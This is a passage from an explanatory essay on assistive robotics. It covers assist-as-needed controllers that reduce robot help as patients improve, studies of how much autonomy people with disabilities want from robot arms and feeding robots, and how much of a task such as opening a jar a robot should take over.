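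Suppose, using made-up figures, that f is 0.4, g is 2 newtons per centimetre and the robot is helping with 10 newtons of force. The help falls to 4 newtons after one accurate step and to 1.6 after another. If the next step is 3 centimetres off, the help rises to 0.4 × 1.6 + 2 × 3, or about 6.6 newtons.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind by having the robot minimise a cost:

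cost = ½ × error² + ½ × λ × help²

The number λ sets how much the robot should avoid helping. In simulations, a robot with a very small λ reacted strongly to every error and never stopped helping, while one with a large λ allowed large errors.

They modelled the person with a similar rule. When movements are accurate, people also gradually relax, and earlier measurements of ten people walking suggested that their muscles keep about 76% of the extra force from one step to the next. The robot's forgetting factor is then:

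f = 0.76 ÷ (λ × K² + 1)

K is the stiffness of the leg, about 3 newtons per centimetre. The researchers set λ to 0.1, which makes f 0.4. For any λ above zero, f is below 0.76, so the robot relaxes faster than the person.

If the person and the robot each began by contributing 10 newtons, the person's share would fall to 4.4 newtons after three accurate steps. The robot's would fall to 0.6 newtons with f at 0.4, but only to 7.3 with f at 0.9. In practice, errors would appear as the total force fell, and both would respond, but whichever reduces its force more slowly ends up supplying most of the total.

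Emken and colleagues tested the controller on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot attached to one leg pushed it upwards at each step with about 6% of the person's body weight, to imitate an impairment. The robot then helped by cancelling some of that push. At first the help never faded completely, partly because a person's steps naturally vary in height. The researchers therefore made the robot ignore errors within three standard deviations of the person's normal step, a range that covers 99.7% of normal steps. The help could then fade to zero while still preventing large errors.

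These participants could learn to overcome the push completely, but someone with a damaged nervous system may not be able to. If a patient reaches a limit, the rule should bring help back when errors grow, so the help may settle at the level the patient still needs. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer report that the stroke patients who had let the arm robot do the lifting worked harder after researchers added a forgetting factor to the robot, and their errors grew only slightly.

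Engineers are still trying to reduce slacking. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* (2026) describes the general approach as leaving patients in control when they can move on their own and helping only when their performance falls below an acceptable level. There is more evidence that such controllers increase effort than that they improve recovery. In one comparison, patients who got help that adapted to their performance improved more than patients in earlier studies who did not, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

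### What users prefer

A robot that gradually stops helping would be useless to someone with a permanent injury who wants dinner. Still, studies of user preferences don't clearly show that such a person wants the robot to do everything.

Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch objects with a robot arm. Over three weeks, one group steered the arm themselves, while the other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm grasped it automatically. By the end, both groups took about the same time. People in the automatic group had to do significantly less, but they were no more satisfied than those who steered the arm themselves.

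*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier report on the same study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives the scores. On a scale from −3 to 3 for the effect of a device on a person's life, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Self-esteem, one of the three parts of the score, was slightly higher in the automatic group. Each person used only one mode, so the scores don't directly measure which mode people preferred. In interviews, however, participants in the manual group said they liked being in charge.

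In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied, but in the manual group, satisfaction had little to do with speed or the number of commands. People may forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's. Those who steered the arm manually also got faster over the three weeks, which may have been satisfying in itself.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied a robot that feeds people pieces of fruit with a fork. In the mode with the least autonomy, the user chose the food, the angle of the fork for picking it up, the angle for bringing it to the mouth, and when to approach. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of the last three decisions itself. The researchers also had the robot make mistakes in some trials and correct them on the second attempt.

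Ten people with limited movement tried these modes, and eight more watched videos of them. Neither group significantly preferred any level of autonomy. This is weak evidence that they had no preference, because the groups were small and the modes were quite similar. Automating one decision still left the user to make the others, and participants didn't find that it reduced their effort.

Even the least autonomous mode automated far more than a joystick does. One participant who had used a robot arm without automatic features estimated that steering it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The trials averaged about a minute and a half. Participants accepted the extra effort of making decisions when it meant a few button presses, but they might have felt differently about steering the fork.

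Participants' comments show that people care about some decisions more than others. One wanted to give a single command and let the robot work out the rest, but also wanted to control its speed. Another preferred the robot to work alone and ask what to do only if it failed to pick up the food. On average, participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making mistakes in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. None noticed when the robot waited an extra five seconds after they opened their mouth.

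For some participants, doing something themselves meant doing it without another person. "Sometimes I wanna eat by myself and be by myself," one said. A robot that does almost all the work of feeding them can serve that goal well, but it would get in the way of someone who enjoys steering the robot arm. The wheelchair users in the 2025 trial by Styler and colleagues were similarly divided about the robot's help.

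### How much of the task to do

Suppose a woman with weak hands wants soup from a jar. A robot could make the soup, open the jar and leave the rest to her, or hold the jar still while she turns the lid.

Making the soup saves her the most effort, but it also requires the most knowledge of her preferences, such as how hot she likes it and whether she wants the whole jar. If she enjoys cooking or is trying to strengthen her grip, the robot has taken away the part she cared about. This option suits tasks she would rather leave to someone else.

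When a robot opens a jar of soup for a woman who is struggling with the lid, it has to infer only her next step. If she has other plans for the soup than the robot assumed, she can still follow them. But if opening the jar is her hand exercise for the day, the robot should leave even that small step to her.

Holding the jar steady leaves the work and the decisions to the woman. Toddlers often help in this way. A child who returns a man's marker doesn't finish his drawing, and one who opens the cabinet usually leaves him to put the magazines inside. COACH, the program that prompted people with dementia, also left them to wash their own hands. The drawback is that the task may still be too hard. The woman may be unable to turn the lid even when the jar is steady, and then she has no soup.

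Empowerment methods, which increase what a person can bring about, don't settle the choice either, because a woman who can get any jar opened by pressing a button still has plenty of options even if her grip is getting weaker.

She may want different help with the same jar on different days, so a single autonomy setting for the robot won't suit her. It would be better to let her choose for each task and change her mind partway through. The robot could start by holding the jar, offer to loosen the lid if the lid doesn't move, and let her do the turning again next time unless she says otherwise.
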